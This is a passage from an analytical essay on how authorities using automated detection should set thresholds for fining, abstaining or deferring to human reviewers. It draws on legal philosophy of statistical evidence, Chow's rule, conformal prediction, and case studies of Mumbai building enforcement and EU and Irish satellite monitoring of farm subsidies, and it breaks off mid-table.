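Correct decisions have costs too. If every fine, right or wrong, takes 60 in staff time, the threshold in the example rises from 90% to 96%. Elkan warned that people who include such costs often measure them from different starting points. In his example, the cost table for a published set of loan data listed a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash either way. A tax office could similarly count the same 100 twice, as a loss when it misses a violation and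 as a gain when it collects, which would lower the threshold from 90% to 82%. Elkan recommended measuring everything from the position before the decision.

### From a loudspeaker to a demolition order

An authority rarely chooses only between punishing and doing nothing. It can write, fine or demolish, and each step up needs its own threshold. For each step, c_FP is the extra harm that the harsher action does to an innocent person, and c_FN is the extra harm it prevents if the violation is real. For a suspected illegal floor on a building, with invented costs, the thresholds might be:

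| Step | Extra harm if the floor is lawful | Extra harm prevented if it is illegal | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| From nothing to a letter | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| From a letter to a fine | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| From a fine to demolition | 99,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

A single threshold of 90% would be too high for sending letters and too low for demolition. The authority would fail to write to many owners whom a letter might have persuaded, and one in ten of the floors it demolished at a score of exactly 90% would be lawful. The thresholds would change if a floor were about to collapse, since acting might then save many lives. But a danger like that usually justifies clearing the building first, which does far less harm to a lawful owner than demolition.

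Some actions justify thresholds well below 50%. Elkan noted that a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine. With his illustrative costs, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the risk of fraud passes about 4%, because a wrong refusal merely annoys the customer. That threshold would be far too low for stopping someone's housing benefit, even though the detection software might be much the same.

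Mumbai is using or planning automated detection for both mild and severe enforcement. The city's governing body, the Brihanmumbai Municipal Corporation (BMC), has put a camera at a spot in the Mahim district where people dump rubbish. The software plays an audio warning when it detects dumping, according to Rediff's *BMC installs AI-powered camera to curb garbage dumping in Mumbai* (2026). The BMC has identified 286 such spots, and by early December 2026 it had installed a second camera, in Vile Parle, according to Mid-Day's *Mumbai* (2026). A mistaken warning causes a passer-by a moment's embarrassment, so even a fairly inaccurate camera could do more good than harm.

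A plan that the BMC's General Body approved in July 2026 could have much heavier consequences. Bhujbal (2026) reported in *BMC Approves AI, Drone, Satellite Tech To Detect Illegal Constructions And Encroachments* that the General Body told the administration to develop an AI-based system for detecting illegal construction, survey the city regularly by drone and satellite, and prepare an action plan with deadlines. The system is meant to find new buildings, additional floors and structural alterations early. A councillor, Tajinder Singh Tiwana, expected "faster enforcement". Bhujbal's report doesn't mention demolition, but the BMC already demolishes what it judges illegal. In August it removed alterations from nine flats in one building, according to Mid-Day's *BMC demolitions in Mumbai* (2026).

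Early detection reduces the harm from both errors, provided that the city uses the early warning to ask for the permit and doesn't simply demolish sooner. An order to stop work on a half-built floor causes a lawful owner some delay, and if the floor is illegal, nobody has moved in yet.

But the pressure on officials is almost entirely about missed violations. Parab-Pandit (2026), in a Free Press Journal article on Mumbai's demolition record, used official data to criticise the city for doing too little. Between March 2016 and October 2026 the city received 98,689 complaints that Parab-Pandit called "genuine", meaning only that they were not duplicates. It issued 57,521 notices and judged demolition necessary in 29,916 cases, fewer than a third of the complaints. It had completed 13,211 of those demolitions, or 44%. Parab-Pandit also reported that the city cleared illegal structures from a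 plot reserved for a bus station only after the Supreme Court ordered a freeze on the municipal commissioner's salary.

An official in that position has a strong personal reason to avoid false negatives. The published figures include 15,318 demolitions still pending across the city but no count of mistaken demolitions. If the city had been exactly 99% sure in each of the 13,211 cases, it would have demolished about 132 lawful structures.

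### An agency that counts only revenue

The formula works with whatever costs the agency enters, so an agency that ignores citizens' losses can apply it correctly and still do great harm. Suppose a fine is 200 and every real violator pays. Of the innocent people fined, 40% pay to end the matter and 60% contest the fine, which costs the agency 50 each time. The agency then gains an average of 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 50 = 50 from each innocent person it fines, so its accounts show a false positive as a negative cost.

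Elkan considered costs reasonable only if a wrong decision costs more than a right one. If acting against an innocent person costs no more than leaving them alone, while missing a violation still costs something, the lowest-cost policy is to treat every case as a violation. The agency in the example would make the most money by fining everyone, so better detection software would not help it.

The agency's incentives improve as more people contest their fines. Once more than 80% of innocent people do so, the agency loses money by fining them. At 90%, it loses an average of 25 on each, and its threshold is 25/225, or 11%, so it would still fine someone who was about 89% likely to be innocent. It would also gain from making fines harder to contest, because each innocent person who gave up would pay the fine instead of costing the agency money.

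Real agencies have to follow the law as well as their budgets, and none is likely to use such a table openly. A milder version of the same mistake is common, though. It is easy, for example, to treat the French pool programme's proceeds as a measure of its success. Correcting the formula means including in c_FP the money and time an innocent person loses and the distress they suffer, although none of these appears in the agency's accounts.

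### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

Two imaginary cases have made many philosophers and lawyers doubt that an authority should punish whenever the probability is high enough, even if the scores are calibrated and the costs are estimated honestly.

In the first, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can tell who paid. Any given spectator is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, just above the civil standard. The organisers could therefore sue any spectator and win, and by suing all 1,000 they could collect from everyone, including the 499 who had paid.

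In the second case, devised by the legal scholar Laurence Tribe in 1971, a bus runs down Mrs Brown. She is colour-blind and nobody else saw the accident, but the Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town. Most people feel that she should not win against Blue Bus on that figure alone. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) sharpened the problem by comparing a version in which Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses with one in which a witness who is right about 70% of the time says that the bus was blue. Courts readily accept the witness and typically reject the market share, although the probability of a mistake is the same. This is the proof paradox, and if the courts are right, proof must require something besides a high probability.

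In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that the missing element is a causal connection. If a taxi looked red to a witness, its being red would explain why. A company's share of the taxis in town neither caused the accident nor resulted from it. Evidence can also concern a cause of the accident. If the red taxi company had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would help explain why a red taxi crashed.

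Thomson accepted some uses of statistical evidence. For example, if the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, the difference suggests an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why the employer rejected a particular applicant.

Thomson thought causal connection mattered because of luck. A jury that convicts by tossing a coin acts unjustly even if the defendant turns out to be guilty. A jury that relies on market share has a much better reason for its verdict, but if the verdict is true, that is still only luck. Thomson suggested that a just verdict needs something that guarantees its truth, as a taxi's red colour would guarantee the truth of a witness's impression that it was red if the colour caused the impression. The jury need not be certain that it has such a guarantee, but it must be surer as the harm of a mistake grows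 relative to the harm of an omission. Her account therefore still compares harms, but uses the comparison to set how probable it must be that the jury has the right kind of evidence. She offered this as an explanation of why statistical evidence troubles people, and said only that she felt "considerable sympathy" with them.

Enoch and colleagues placed her argument within a causal theory of knowledge, which they rejected in favour of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had not been blue, the witness would probably not have said it was, and the court would not have blamed Blue Bus. Market share does not provide this sensitivity, because the company's share would have been the same whichever bus hit Mrs Brown.

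Enoch and colleagues then asked why a court should care. Suppose you must choose between two legal systems for your children. One convicts only on sensitive evidence, and the other convicts fewer innocent people. They thought it plainly right to choose the second, and so concluded that a theory of knowledge cannot justify excluding accurate statistics.

Their legal argument is about incentives. If 98% of a crowd sneaks into a stadium and courts convict on that figure, a court will convict John even if he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. Punishment deters only if it depends on what the person does. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch and his co-authors stressed again that this argument, rather than the theory of knowledge, supports their conclusion about the law. They see no practical reason to exclude statistics where relying on them does not damage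 incentives. The legal scholar Michael Pardo has argued that the relevant property is instead safety, which means roughly that the court could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre (2019) replied in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* that they doubted the value of safety.

The philosopher Sarah Moss kept the knowledge requirement but applied it to the judge's confidence. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a judge in a civil case must be at least 50% confident that the defendant is liable, and that confidence must amount to knowledge. A judge may be confident on the basis of market share alone, but that confidence isn't knowledge, because nothing has ruled out that this accident was one of the exceptions. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argued for rejecting the account because it depends on a moral rule, roughly that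 one should keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a generalisation. If that rule fails, so does Moss's explanation of why the statistics aren't enough.

### The case for relying on probability

Defenders of probabilistic proof start with the errors courts make when they refuse statistics. In 100 accidents like Mrs Brown's, a court that always blamed Blue Bus would be wrong 20 times, while a court that always dismissed the claim would be wrong 80 times and the victims would bear the loss. Some defenders see the preference for witnesses as an unjustified bias, because psychologists have found eyewitnesses unreliable and easy to influence. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) grants that statistics may fail to produce knowledge but denies that a court needs knowledge to reach a verdict.

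Under this rule, Blue Bus would pay for all 100 accidents, including the 20 it did not cause. The other company would pay for none, so it would have little financial reason to drive carefully. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, objected that such verdicts would penalise a company for being large.

Another reply is that all evidence is statistical in the end, since a witness's word is worth only as much as the record of similar witnesses. This is probably true, but Thomson could accept it. On her view, statistics about a witness help determine how likely it is that the taxi's colour caused the testimony, whereas statistics about taxis in town do not.

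Some defenders think that probability theory, used properly, already explains the discomfort. The legal scholar Dale Nance argued that a claimant should lose if evidence one would expect to see is missing. Mrs Brown could presumably have asked for timetables or repair records, so her failure to produce any is suspicious. This reply is weaker for the rodeo, where by assumption nobody can find more evidence. Others look at the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the defendant is liable divided by its probability if not. Blue Bus's market share would be the same either way, so the ratio is 1 and the market share is no evidence about this accident. But the philosopher Christian Dahlman argued that on plausible assumptions the ratio is well above 1.

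Courts sometimes accept a number almost on its own. American appeal courts have upheld convictions based on little more than a DNA match from a database search. In one case in 2008, a Missouri judge cited odds of one in a quintillion that someone else had left the material. But Enoch and colleagues regard DNA as sensitive, because if the defendant had not left the material, the laboratory would almost certainly not have found a match. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that a number like Blue Bus's market share would be enough. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), writing about English family cases, argued that the laws of probability protect courts from contradictory findings, but did not claim that explicit calculation is necessary or sufficient for good fact-finding.

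The dispute matters more for automated enforcement than for the occasional lawsuit. One verdict against Blue Bus would hardly change how anyone drives, but an agency that applies the same statistic to 100,000 people every year is setting a policy, and people will learn whether obeying the rule protects them.

### A pool and a risk score

An aerial photograph of a swimming pool does well on every account of the right kind of evidence. The pool causes the blue rectangle in the picture, which is the connection Thomson requires. The flag is also sensitive, because the software would most probably not have marked a pool if there had been none. Yet more than 60% of the French detections were false, because homes without pools far outnumber undeclared pools. A flag can therefore be the right kind of evidence and still be much too weak to act on. The evidence would pass a threshold of 90% only after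 the officials' check, when more than 94% of owners confirmed their pools.

The photograph is evidence only that the pool exists, and having a pool is legal. The accusation is that the owner failed to declare it, and the evidence for that comes from a register. If a clerk lost the owner's declaration, the software would report the same mismatch as if the owner had never filed one.

Suppose a benefits department studies past investigations and finds that 95% of claimants who changed jobs and moved house in the same year had claimed too much. The department has tested its scores and found them calibrated, and it gives a new claimant who fits this profile a score of 95%. If a wrongful penalty has a cost of 900 and a missed overpayment has a cost of 100, the threshold is 90%, so under the formula the department should impose a penalty.

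Enoch and colleagues' objection fits this case closely. If the claimant had reported every payment correctly, she would still have changed jobs and moved house, and her score would still be 95%. The score flags everyone with her profile, honest or not, so careful reporting doesn't protect her. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a related flaw. It inferred debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year, and the average was the same whether or not the person had reported each fortnight's income correctly.

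Thomson's view is less clear-cut. Changing jobs can cause people to misreport their earnings, so the profile may have some of the forward-looking connection that the drunken party had. That connection would be weak, and it would not cover a feature such as postcode that is only correlated with overclaiming. Evidence from the claimant's own records would satisfy both accounts much better. If her employer's payroll shows more income than she declared, what she wrote on the form largely caused the gap.

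A defender of the score can reply that ignoring it would do about twice as much harm as acting on it. If 100 claimants fit the profile, penalising all of them harms five innocent people, for a total harm of 4,500, while penalising none of them misses 95 violations, for a total harm of 9,500.

But the department can also ask for payslips. If that costs 20 per claimant and always settles the matter, asking all 100 costs 2,000, which is less than either alternative. At these costs, asking is the best choice for any probability between 20% and about 98%. Someone who cares only about probability and cost would therefore agree with Thomson and Enoch that the department shouldn't penalise this claimant yet, for the same reason that Nance would have sent Mrs Brown to look for timetables.

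They would disagree if the employer had closed and the payslips were gone. The defender would penalise the claimant at 95%, and Thomson would probably refuse. Enoch and colleagues would ask how the penalty would affect other claimants' reasons for reporting honestly. Even a department that refused to penalise her would have to decide whether to keep paying the benefit.

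## Abstention when the evidence is inconclusive

When a benefits office can't tell whether a claim is correct, its software can abstain and return "no verdict". Until the claim is resolved, the office either continues or stops the claimant's payments, and that choice largely determines whether abstention helps her. Deciding when to abstain is easier, because the office can calculate it.

### Chow's rule

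C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, showed in 1957 and 1970 when such a machine should refuse to name a character. His rule extends the cost threshold for acting with a third option, abstaining. Suppose again that a wrongful fine costs 900 and a missed violation costs 100, and that a reviewer can establish the truth for 30. If p is the probability of a violation, the expected cost is 100p for leaving the case alone, 900(1 − p) for fining, and 30 for a review.

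A review is cheaper than leaving the case alone when 100p > 30, which means when p is above 0.30. It is cheaper than a fine when 900(1 − p) > 30, which means when p is below about 0.97. With c_R for the cost of a review, abstaining is cheapest when:

c_R / c_FN < p < 1 − c_R / c_FP

| Probability of a violation | Leave alone | Fine | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 720 | 30 | Leave alone |
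| 50% | 50 | 450 | 30 | Review |
| 85% | 85 | 135 | 30 | Review |
| 95% | 95 | 45 | 30 | Review |
| 98% | 98 | 18 | 30 | Fine |

Without reviewers, the authority would fine every case above 90%. With them, it should review even a 95% case, because wrongly fining one person in 20 costs an average of 45 per case. The range of cases sent for review narrows as reviews become more expensive. If a review cost 90, the range would shrink to the old 90% threshold, and above that cost abstaining would never be worthwhile.

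The cost of 30 covers only the reviewer's time. If the office also stops payments during the review, and this does 200 of harm to an innocent claimant, the expected cost of a review becomes 30 + 200(1 − p). Reviewing then has the lowest expected cost only when p is between about 0.77 and 0.96. When p is 0.5, a review costs 130 on average, compared with 50 for leaving the claim alone. Although the reviewers are as quick and accurate as before, most of the people the office might send to them would be better off if it did nothing.

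### How many cases to leave undecided

An office that can't quantify the harm from its mistakes can still see how its error rate changes as it decides fewer cases. Researchers call this approach selective classification and measure it by coverage, the share of cases the system decides, and by the error rate among those decisions. For example, a calibrated program might flag 1,000 claims and score each by its probability of being a violation, with 400 at 98%, 300 at 90%, 200 at 70% and 100 at 50%. The office treats every claim above a minimum score as a violation and abstains on the rest.

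| Minimum score | Claims decided | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 70% | 900 | 98 | 10.9% |
| 90% | 700 | 38 | 5.4% |
| 98% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% |

The program is the same in every row. A supplier could advertise an error rate of 2% without mentioning that staff would have to settle 600 of every 1,000 flags. At the costs above, this policy would still be the best choice, because eight wrongful fines and 600 reviews would cost 25,200, while the cheapest policy without reviews would cost 53,200. The undecided cases may also come mostly from one group of citizens, who would then wait longer than everyone else.

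With conformal prediction, the office instead chooses an error rate, and the data determine how often it must abstain. For an error rate of 5%, it might take 199 past claims whose true status it knows and which were not used to train the program. It scores each claim by how poorly the program's prediction matched the true answer, for example as one minus the probability that the program gave to that answer. The 190th smallest score becomes the cut-off. For a new claim, the office scores both possible answers, "correct" and "incorrect", and keeps each one whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

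If the cut-off is 0.80 and a claim is scored as 60% likely to be incorrect, the answer "incorrect" has a strangeness of 0.40 and "correct" has a strangeness of 0.60. Both are below the cut-off, so both answers remain and there is no verdict. At a score of 90%, "correct" has a strangeness of 0.90, which is above the cut-off, so only "incorrect" remains.

The remaining answers include the truth at least 95% of the time if the new claim comes from the same population as the old ones. The new claim's strangeness is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 when compared with the 199 old claims, so it ranks among the lowest 190 in 95% of cases. The guarantee holds even for a poor program, but such a program keeps both answers more often.

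However, the 95% is an average over all claims. If only 2% of claims were incorrect, a program that always answered "correct" would be right 98% of the time and catch nobody. The usual remedy is to set separate cut-offs using known violations and known lawful cases. The system would then rule out "correct" for at most 5% of lawful claims. This matches the JRC's 5% target for farm monitoring and is just as weak when violations are rare. The method also needs enough known violations. If field observers found only 23 breaches in a territory, the most unusual one would set the cut-off, so a single odd field could determine how often the system abstained.

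### A confident score for an unfamiliar case

Some cases remain unclear however many similar ones a program is trained on. If two kinds of wheat look the same from space, more training won't distinguish them, but a seed label will. Devos and colleagues named durum wheat as a crop that satellites cannot identify, and suggested automatically asking the farmer for evidence.

A case unlike anything in the training data is more dangerous, because the program may give it a confident score. A program with only two categories, "pool" and "no pool", has to divide 100% between them, whatever is in the photograph. Suppose each extra point on a scale of blueness triples the odds of a pool. If the bluest pools in the training photographs score 5 and get odds of 9 to 1, a painted roof that is bluer still and scores 8 gets odds of 243 to 1, or a 99.6% probability of being a pool.

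Chow's rule can't catch this mistake because it relies on the score, which would lead to a fine without a review. The authority needs a separate test of whether the case resembles the training data. It can measure how far a photograph lies from the nearest training examples, or train several programs on different samples and abstain when their answers differ, although they may all misjudge the roof in the same way. Conformal prediction can help if the authority uses distance from known examples as its measure of strangeness. The roof might then be too far from the examples for either answer to be accepted, and this empty result is a clear sign of an unfamiliar case.

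An authority can also list in advance the cases that its software should not decide. Devos and colleagues let countries do this for crops too rare to provide reliable training examples, and check those fields with other evidence, such as photographs. Forbidden practices are even harder for software to judge. The programs mostly learn from farmers' own declarations, and there is no training data for forbidden practices, according to EuroGeographics' *Use of Sentinel images for the new CAP monitoring system* (2023), a set of slides from a workshop on map data quality.

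### Five lights for a farm parcel

The JRC's 2018 design for monitoring farm subsidies contains all these elements, with abstention as a normal result. It starts with signals, series of measurements of the same land over time. Sentinel-2 satellites measure reflected sunlight, and Sentinel-1 satellites measure radio echoes. A marker is a recorded event in a signal, such as growth, mowing or the appearance of bare soil. For example, the software might record bare soil when an index of soil colour is positive in two consecutive images. Each marker has limits suited to the region and the crop, so the dates for bare soil differ between maize and winter wheat.

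The declared crop determines which markers should appear. A hay meadow should be green all year, with a drop in vegetation after each cut. Compliance rules list the markers that are enough for payment. One sign of farming can be enough for the basic subsidy, while a payment for a particular crop requires every marker that distinguishes that crop from the alternatives. Non-compliance rules list markers that contradict the declaration, such as bare soil on grassland that the farmer may not plough. Devos and colleagues preferred markers to neural networks for live decisions partly because farmers could understand markers more easily.

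Each parcel then gets one of five lights:

| Light | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | The parcel is compliant |
| Red | The parcel is non-compliant |
| Yellow | The evidence supports neither conclusion |
| Flashing yellow | The farmer or another source must supply more evidence |
| Flashing blue | An expert must judge the case |

A parcel turns red only if a marker contradicts the farmer's declaration. If the software finds no sign of mowing by the end of the season, the parcel turns yellow, since clouds may have hidden the cut. The farmer should get a reminder shortly before the mowing deadline.

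Experts are expensive, so the design sends them inconclusive parcels only when enough money is at stake. The authority adds up the payments in doubt across the whole farm. If the total is less than €50, it treats the parcels as green. If the total is between €50 and €250, it sends 5% of the inconclusive parcels to an expert and pays for the rest, but these start the next year as yellow. If the total is above €250, an expert must decide. Experts can re-examine the satellite data, ask for a photograph or, as a last resort, visit the parcel. If even a visit doesn't settle it, the parcel is green for the current year and yellow for the next.

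These limits are a rough version of Chow's rule. If an expert's time costs €50 per parcel, checking a payment smaller than that is never worthwhile. Checking a €250 payment is worthwhile only if at least one in five such parcels is in breach. The default outcome always favours the farmer, and the authority loses little because the amounts are small.

The number of yellow (inconclusive) parcels depends heavily on the images and on how an agency outlines the fields. Malta's paying agency reported in *Planet HHR Time Stacks tests in the 2019 crop season* (Åstrand, Lemajic and Wirnhardt, 2020) that Sentinel-2 was ineffective on 90% of its declared land units. With sharper commercial images, it confirmed tomatoes in 87% of 250 fields and had to follow up the other 13%. The JRC's researchers were less convinced that sharpness was the main problem, because they found that the two kinds of satellite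 produced very similar vegetation curves even for small parcels, and that many inconclusive parcels were pieces of larger fields. Outlining the whole field correctly could settle many of these cases without new evidence.

### After monitoring became mandatory

Every EU country has had to monitor area-based farm subsidies by satellite since 1 January 2023. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1173* (2022) kept the aim of warning farmers early but left out the five lights and the €50 and €250 limits. A country must tell farmers which hectares fail a condition, and it may tell them about inconclusive cases. Farmers can correct or withdraw their claims until a deadline set at least 15 days before the first payment, but not after the authority has announced an on-the-spot check.

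The regulation also changed the default outcome for cases where only a photograph with a recorded location can show that a farmer met a condition. If the farmer sends nothing, the country must treat the condition as not met. A farmer who has no suitable phone therefore gets the same result as one who has nothing to photograph. Such difficulties seem common. In a preliminary survey reported in the European Commission's *The Commission continues to simplify the common agricultural policy for EU farmers* (2024), half of the respondents did not use mobile devices to send such photographs, and about half of those who did had problems.

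The Commission responded by making the photographs optional for national authorities. Its *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2024/2202 de la Comisión* (2024) abolished a 2027 target for monitoring at least 70% of the schemes that only photographs could check. It did not change the rule on silence, which still applies wherever a country chooses to rely on photographs.

National agencies decide how much evidence is enough but have published little about how they do so. EuroGeographics reported that the agencies probably found choosing thresholds difficult and "a bit arbitrary". Standards differed even on the smallest field that could be judged from Sentinel-2 images, with some countries accepting a single pixel, which covers 100 square metres, and a JRC study requiring eight. A plot of 500 square metres would get a verdict under the first rule but be too small to judge under the second.

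The slides described the system's general purpose as making red lights disappear, and called it "quite fairer" than the old one. But a red light can disappear because the farmer mowed the field, corrected a mistake on the form, gave up the payment or proved the software wrong. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/149* (2026), countries must count the non-compliant parcels that monitoring found and those still non-compliant after the deadline for corrections. The difference between the two numbers doesn't show how many farmers were innocent.

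The same regulation requires countries to measure wrong decisions in hectares, so one mistake on a 10-hectare field counts as much as 50 mistakes on 0.2-hectare plots. From 2026, the quality check also covers only conditions that remote monitoring can check. The European Commission's *Commission delivers further CAP simplification up to €215 million for farmers* (2026) presents this as a way to reduce farm visits. It will reduce them, but authorities also rely on those visits to find errors in their satellite monitoring.

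By January 2026 the monitoring was in place everywhere, according to a Commission report summarised by Agence Europe. Loudjani, Borio and colleagues (2026), reporting on a workshop of more than 300 participants, found that uneven adoption, complex rules and gaps in the data persisted. The proposed successor is a European Land Monitoring System for 2028–2034.

### Red and yellow in Ireland

Ireland monitors about 1.3 million parcels and rates them green, yellow or red. The Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine's *Area Monitoring System (AMS)* (2021) says that yellow means the results are inconclusive and need more processing. The department's 2026 *Update for participants in the Agri-Climate Rural Environment Scheme (ACRES)* says that green and yellow both indicate "a degree of confidence" in the application and that payments may be made. The department does not notify farmers about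 yellow parcels, according to its answers printed in the Irish Farmers Journal. Most farmers with doubtful parcels therefore benefit without being told.

In Ireland, a farmer whose parcel is marked red gets the request for evidence that the JRC's design intended for inconclusive cases. The notice appears in the farmer's online account, and the department may ask for a photograph taken with its own app. The farmer can accept the finding, reject it or withdraw the parcel. In 2023 the department withheld payment until the farmer had resolved the matter, according to the farming news site Agriland (2023).

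The boundary between yellow and red has also moved. The Irish Farmers Journal lists "no evidence of agricultural activity" among the reasons for a red light, along with no evidence that a farmer has sown winter bird food. Under the JRC's rules, the absence of a marker alone would normally have led to yellow. The department may require stronger signs of neglect than "no evidence" suggests. But grazing and mowing are hard to see by radar, as the department acknowledges, and clouds often block the optical satellites, so some properly used pasture may look idle. The owners of such fields must prove that they farm, whereas a system that abstained would have continued to pay them.

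The department notified 9,197 farmers between June and September 2023 and another 107 in October. Agriland's *DAFM issues over 8,900 satellite farm inspection notifications* reported about 8,940 notifications in a later year, probably 2024. In 2025 the number was 5,589, according to Agriland's *Nearly 1,500 AMS notifications issued to farmers* (2026). The department sent 1,447 more in June 2026, all about possible buildings, roads or other artificial surfaces, and planned further rounds for July and August. The fall since 2023 may have happened more because the department has already recorded many old buildings in its register than because the software has improved. The number of notices also doesn't show how many parcels were yellow.

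Farmers answered 92% of notices in 2023 and 85% in 2025, when about 840 went unanswered. There was no separate penalty for not answering in 2023, but a farmer who doesn't answer now may face a delayed or reduced payment. Some of the farmers who didn't answer in 2025 had presumably broken a rule and had nothing to say in their defence. Others may have missed the notice, since only farmers who have signed up get a text message about it.

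In 2023, only 36% of notifications got a reply with a photograph. Irish Farmers Journal (2026) reported that a complete response to the summer's notices required a photograph of each parcel, and that nobody could amend or reopen it afterwards. A farmer who photographs the wrong gate therefore cannot send a better picture, even if the deadline is a month away. The department could allow replacements until the deadline with little added delay, since it has to wait for the other farmers anyway. The July round leaves about six weeks before its deadline of 1 September, but the June and August rounds leave only about two weeks.

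Accepting a finding can also be expensive. If a farm road or building turns out to have been there in earlier years, the department must reduce the payments for those years too. Withdrawing a parcel has milder consequences, but farmers withdrew only 36 parcels in response to the main 2023 notices. One danger of early warnings is that innocent farmers will give up subsidies to avoid an argument, and the low number suggests that few did so by withdrawing. Some may still have accepted a mistaken finding for the same reason.

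### Violators, gaming and full queues

Paying doubtful claims lets some violators through, but it can be much cheaper than reviewing or refusing them. Suppose 10,000 parcels are yellow, the payment for each is €150, a review costs €50 and 10% of the parcels are in breach. If the authority pays for all of them, 1,000 payments are wrong and it loses €150,000. If it reviews them all, it spends €500,000 to prevent that loss. If it refuses them all, it withholds €1.35 million in payments for 9,000 compliant parcels.

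The harder objection is that people will learn where the system abstains. If small, awkwardly shaped plots usually turn yellow, dishonest farmers can make false claims on them. In the example, once more than a third of the yellow parcels were in breach, reviewing all of them would cost less than paying without checking. The authority would need random checks to notice the change. Reviewing 5% of these parcels, or 500, would cost €25,000 and recover only about €7,500, but it would show that the breach rate was between about 7% and 13%, and a rise to 30% would be obvious the following year.

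The JRC's design also adds up the doubtful payments for each farm, so a farmer can't hide €800 of false claims in 20 parcels of €40. An unresolved parcel between the limits starts the next year as yellow, so its owner can't count on being overlooked again. Ireland doesn't announce yellow lights, which makes them harder to exploit but also prevents honest farmers from clearing up a doubt before it becomes a red light in a later season.

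Letting farmers withdraw claims without penalty weakens deterrence more than abstention does. Suppose a false claim is worth €200 and has a 90% chance of turning red. If it turns red, the farmer can withdraw it when the notice arrives and lose nothing. If it doesn't, the farmer keeps the money, so cheating brings in €20 on average. The Commission reasoned that deterrent sanctions are unnecessary when monitoring or administrative checks cover everyone who claims, but in this example cheating is profitable even with full coverage. A €23 fine on withdrawn claims would remove the profit, but compliant farmers who withdrew after a false red would also have to pay it. Random visits to yellow parcels would be a better deterrent, since farmers can't withdraw a claim after the authority has announced a visit.

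The number of cases that people must review depends on how often the system abstains. In a 2025 JRC presentation published by the European Environment Agency, 20 of 1,900 parcels, or about 1%, were inconclusive. At the same rate, Ireland would have about 13,700 inconclusive parcels. If each took half an hour to review, four full-time staff could review them all in a year. At a rate of 10%, Ireland would need 38 staff. The 1% rate comes from an example of corn and grassland, so a country with many small or unusual fields should expect a higher one.

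An overloaded office should abstain less often, because each review now delays somebody else's. If the delay raises the cost of a review from 30 to 60, Chow's range for abstaining shrinks from 0.30–0.97 to 0.60–0.93. At the lower end this is harmless to citizens, since the office drops weak cases that it would have reviewed. At the upper end, the office starts to fine people with a 95% probability of guilt whom it would previously have checked, and one in 20 of them is innocent. It fines them on the same evidence as before because the queue is longer.

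An authority can prevent this by fixing the upper limit at 0.97 and adjusting only the lower one as the queue changes. It would then leave a 95% case alone if no reviewer could reach it, at an expected cost of 95 instead of 45. Over a long backlog, these losses could exceed the salaries of the reviewers it lacks. But the authority would see the losses in its own revenue and have a reason to hire more reviewers, whereas wrongful fines would appear in its accounts as income.

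## Deferral to human reviewers

Hiring more reviewers is worthwhile only if they usually reach the right answer. The calculations for abstention assumed that a reviewer who costs 30 is always right. Real reviewers sometimes confirm a false positive or dismiss a real violation, and these mistakes change which cases an authority should send them.

Under Chow's rule, the software defers a case to a human whenever its score is uncertain, regardless of who the reviewer is. This works well for a native garden, because an inspector who knows plants can visit and settle the matter, but badly for a blurred photograph, because the reviewer sees the same image.

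### Learning to defer

Researchers in a field called learning to defer train software to take the reviewer's abilities into account. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) credits the idea to David Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020. Madras and colleagues' method needs past cases for which the developers know both the truth and what the reviewer decided. For each case, let s be 1 if the software defers and 0 if it decides by itself. The loss, a measure of how bad the outcome is, is then:

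loss = (1 − s) × loss from the software's decision + s × loss from the reviewer's decision

Training reduces the combined errors of the software and the reviewer rather than the software's errors alone, so the software can do poorly on cases the reviewer handles well and improve on the others.

Mozannar and Sontag treated "defer" as a third answer alongside "violation" and "no violation". If all mistakes are equally bad and reviews are free, the best policy is to defer whenever the reviewer is more likely than the software to be right about that case. Suppose the software is 60% sure of its answer for both a garden and a blurred roof. If inspectors are right about 90% of such gardens but only 55% of such roofs, the software should defer the garden and decide the roof itself, whereas Chow's rule would treat both the same way.

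An authority rarely has the records that this training needs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes that a bank that declines a purchase never learns whether it was fraudulent. Similarly, when an enforcement reviewer dismisses a flag, usually nobody finds out whether there was a violation, and when an innocent person pays a fine, the file looks like a success. Software trained on such files could rate a reviewer who confirms every flag as excellent.

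Tests of deferral methods so far give little evidence about real officials. *FiFAR* (2023) notes that researchers often develop these methods on small datasets or with synthetic reviewers, which are programs that imitate people's mistakes. Its own fraud-detection benchmark also uses synthetic reviewers, in 300 test scenarios.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Suppose again that a wrongful fine costs 900, a missed violation costs 100 and a review costs 30. The reviewer now confirms 20% of false positives and misses 10% of violations. If p is the probability of a violation, the expected cost of deferring a case is the reviewer's time plus the cost of both kinds of mistake:

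30 + 0.2 × 900 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × 100 × p = 210 − 170p

The expected loss is still 100p for leaving the case alone and 900(1 − p) for fining. Deferral has a lower expected loss than leaving the case alone when p is above 210/270, or about 0.78, and a lower expected loss than fining when p is below 690/730, or about 0.95. With a perfect reviewer, deferral was the best option for p between 0.30 and 0.97.

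| Probability of a violation | Leave alone | Fine | Defer to this reviewer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
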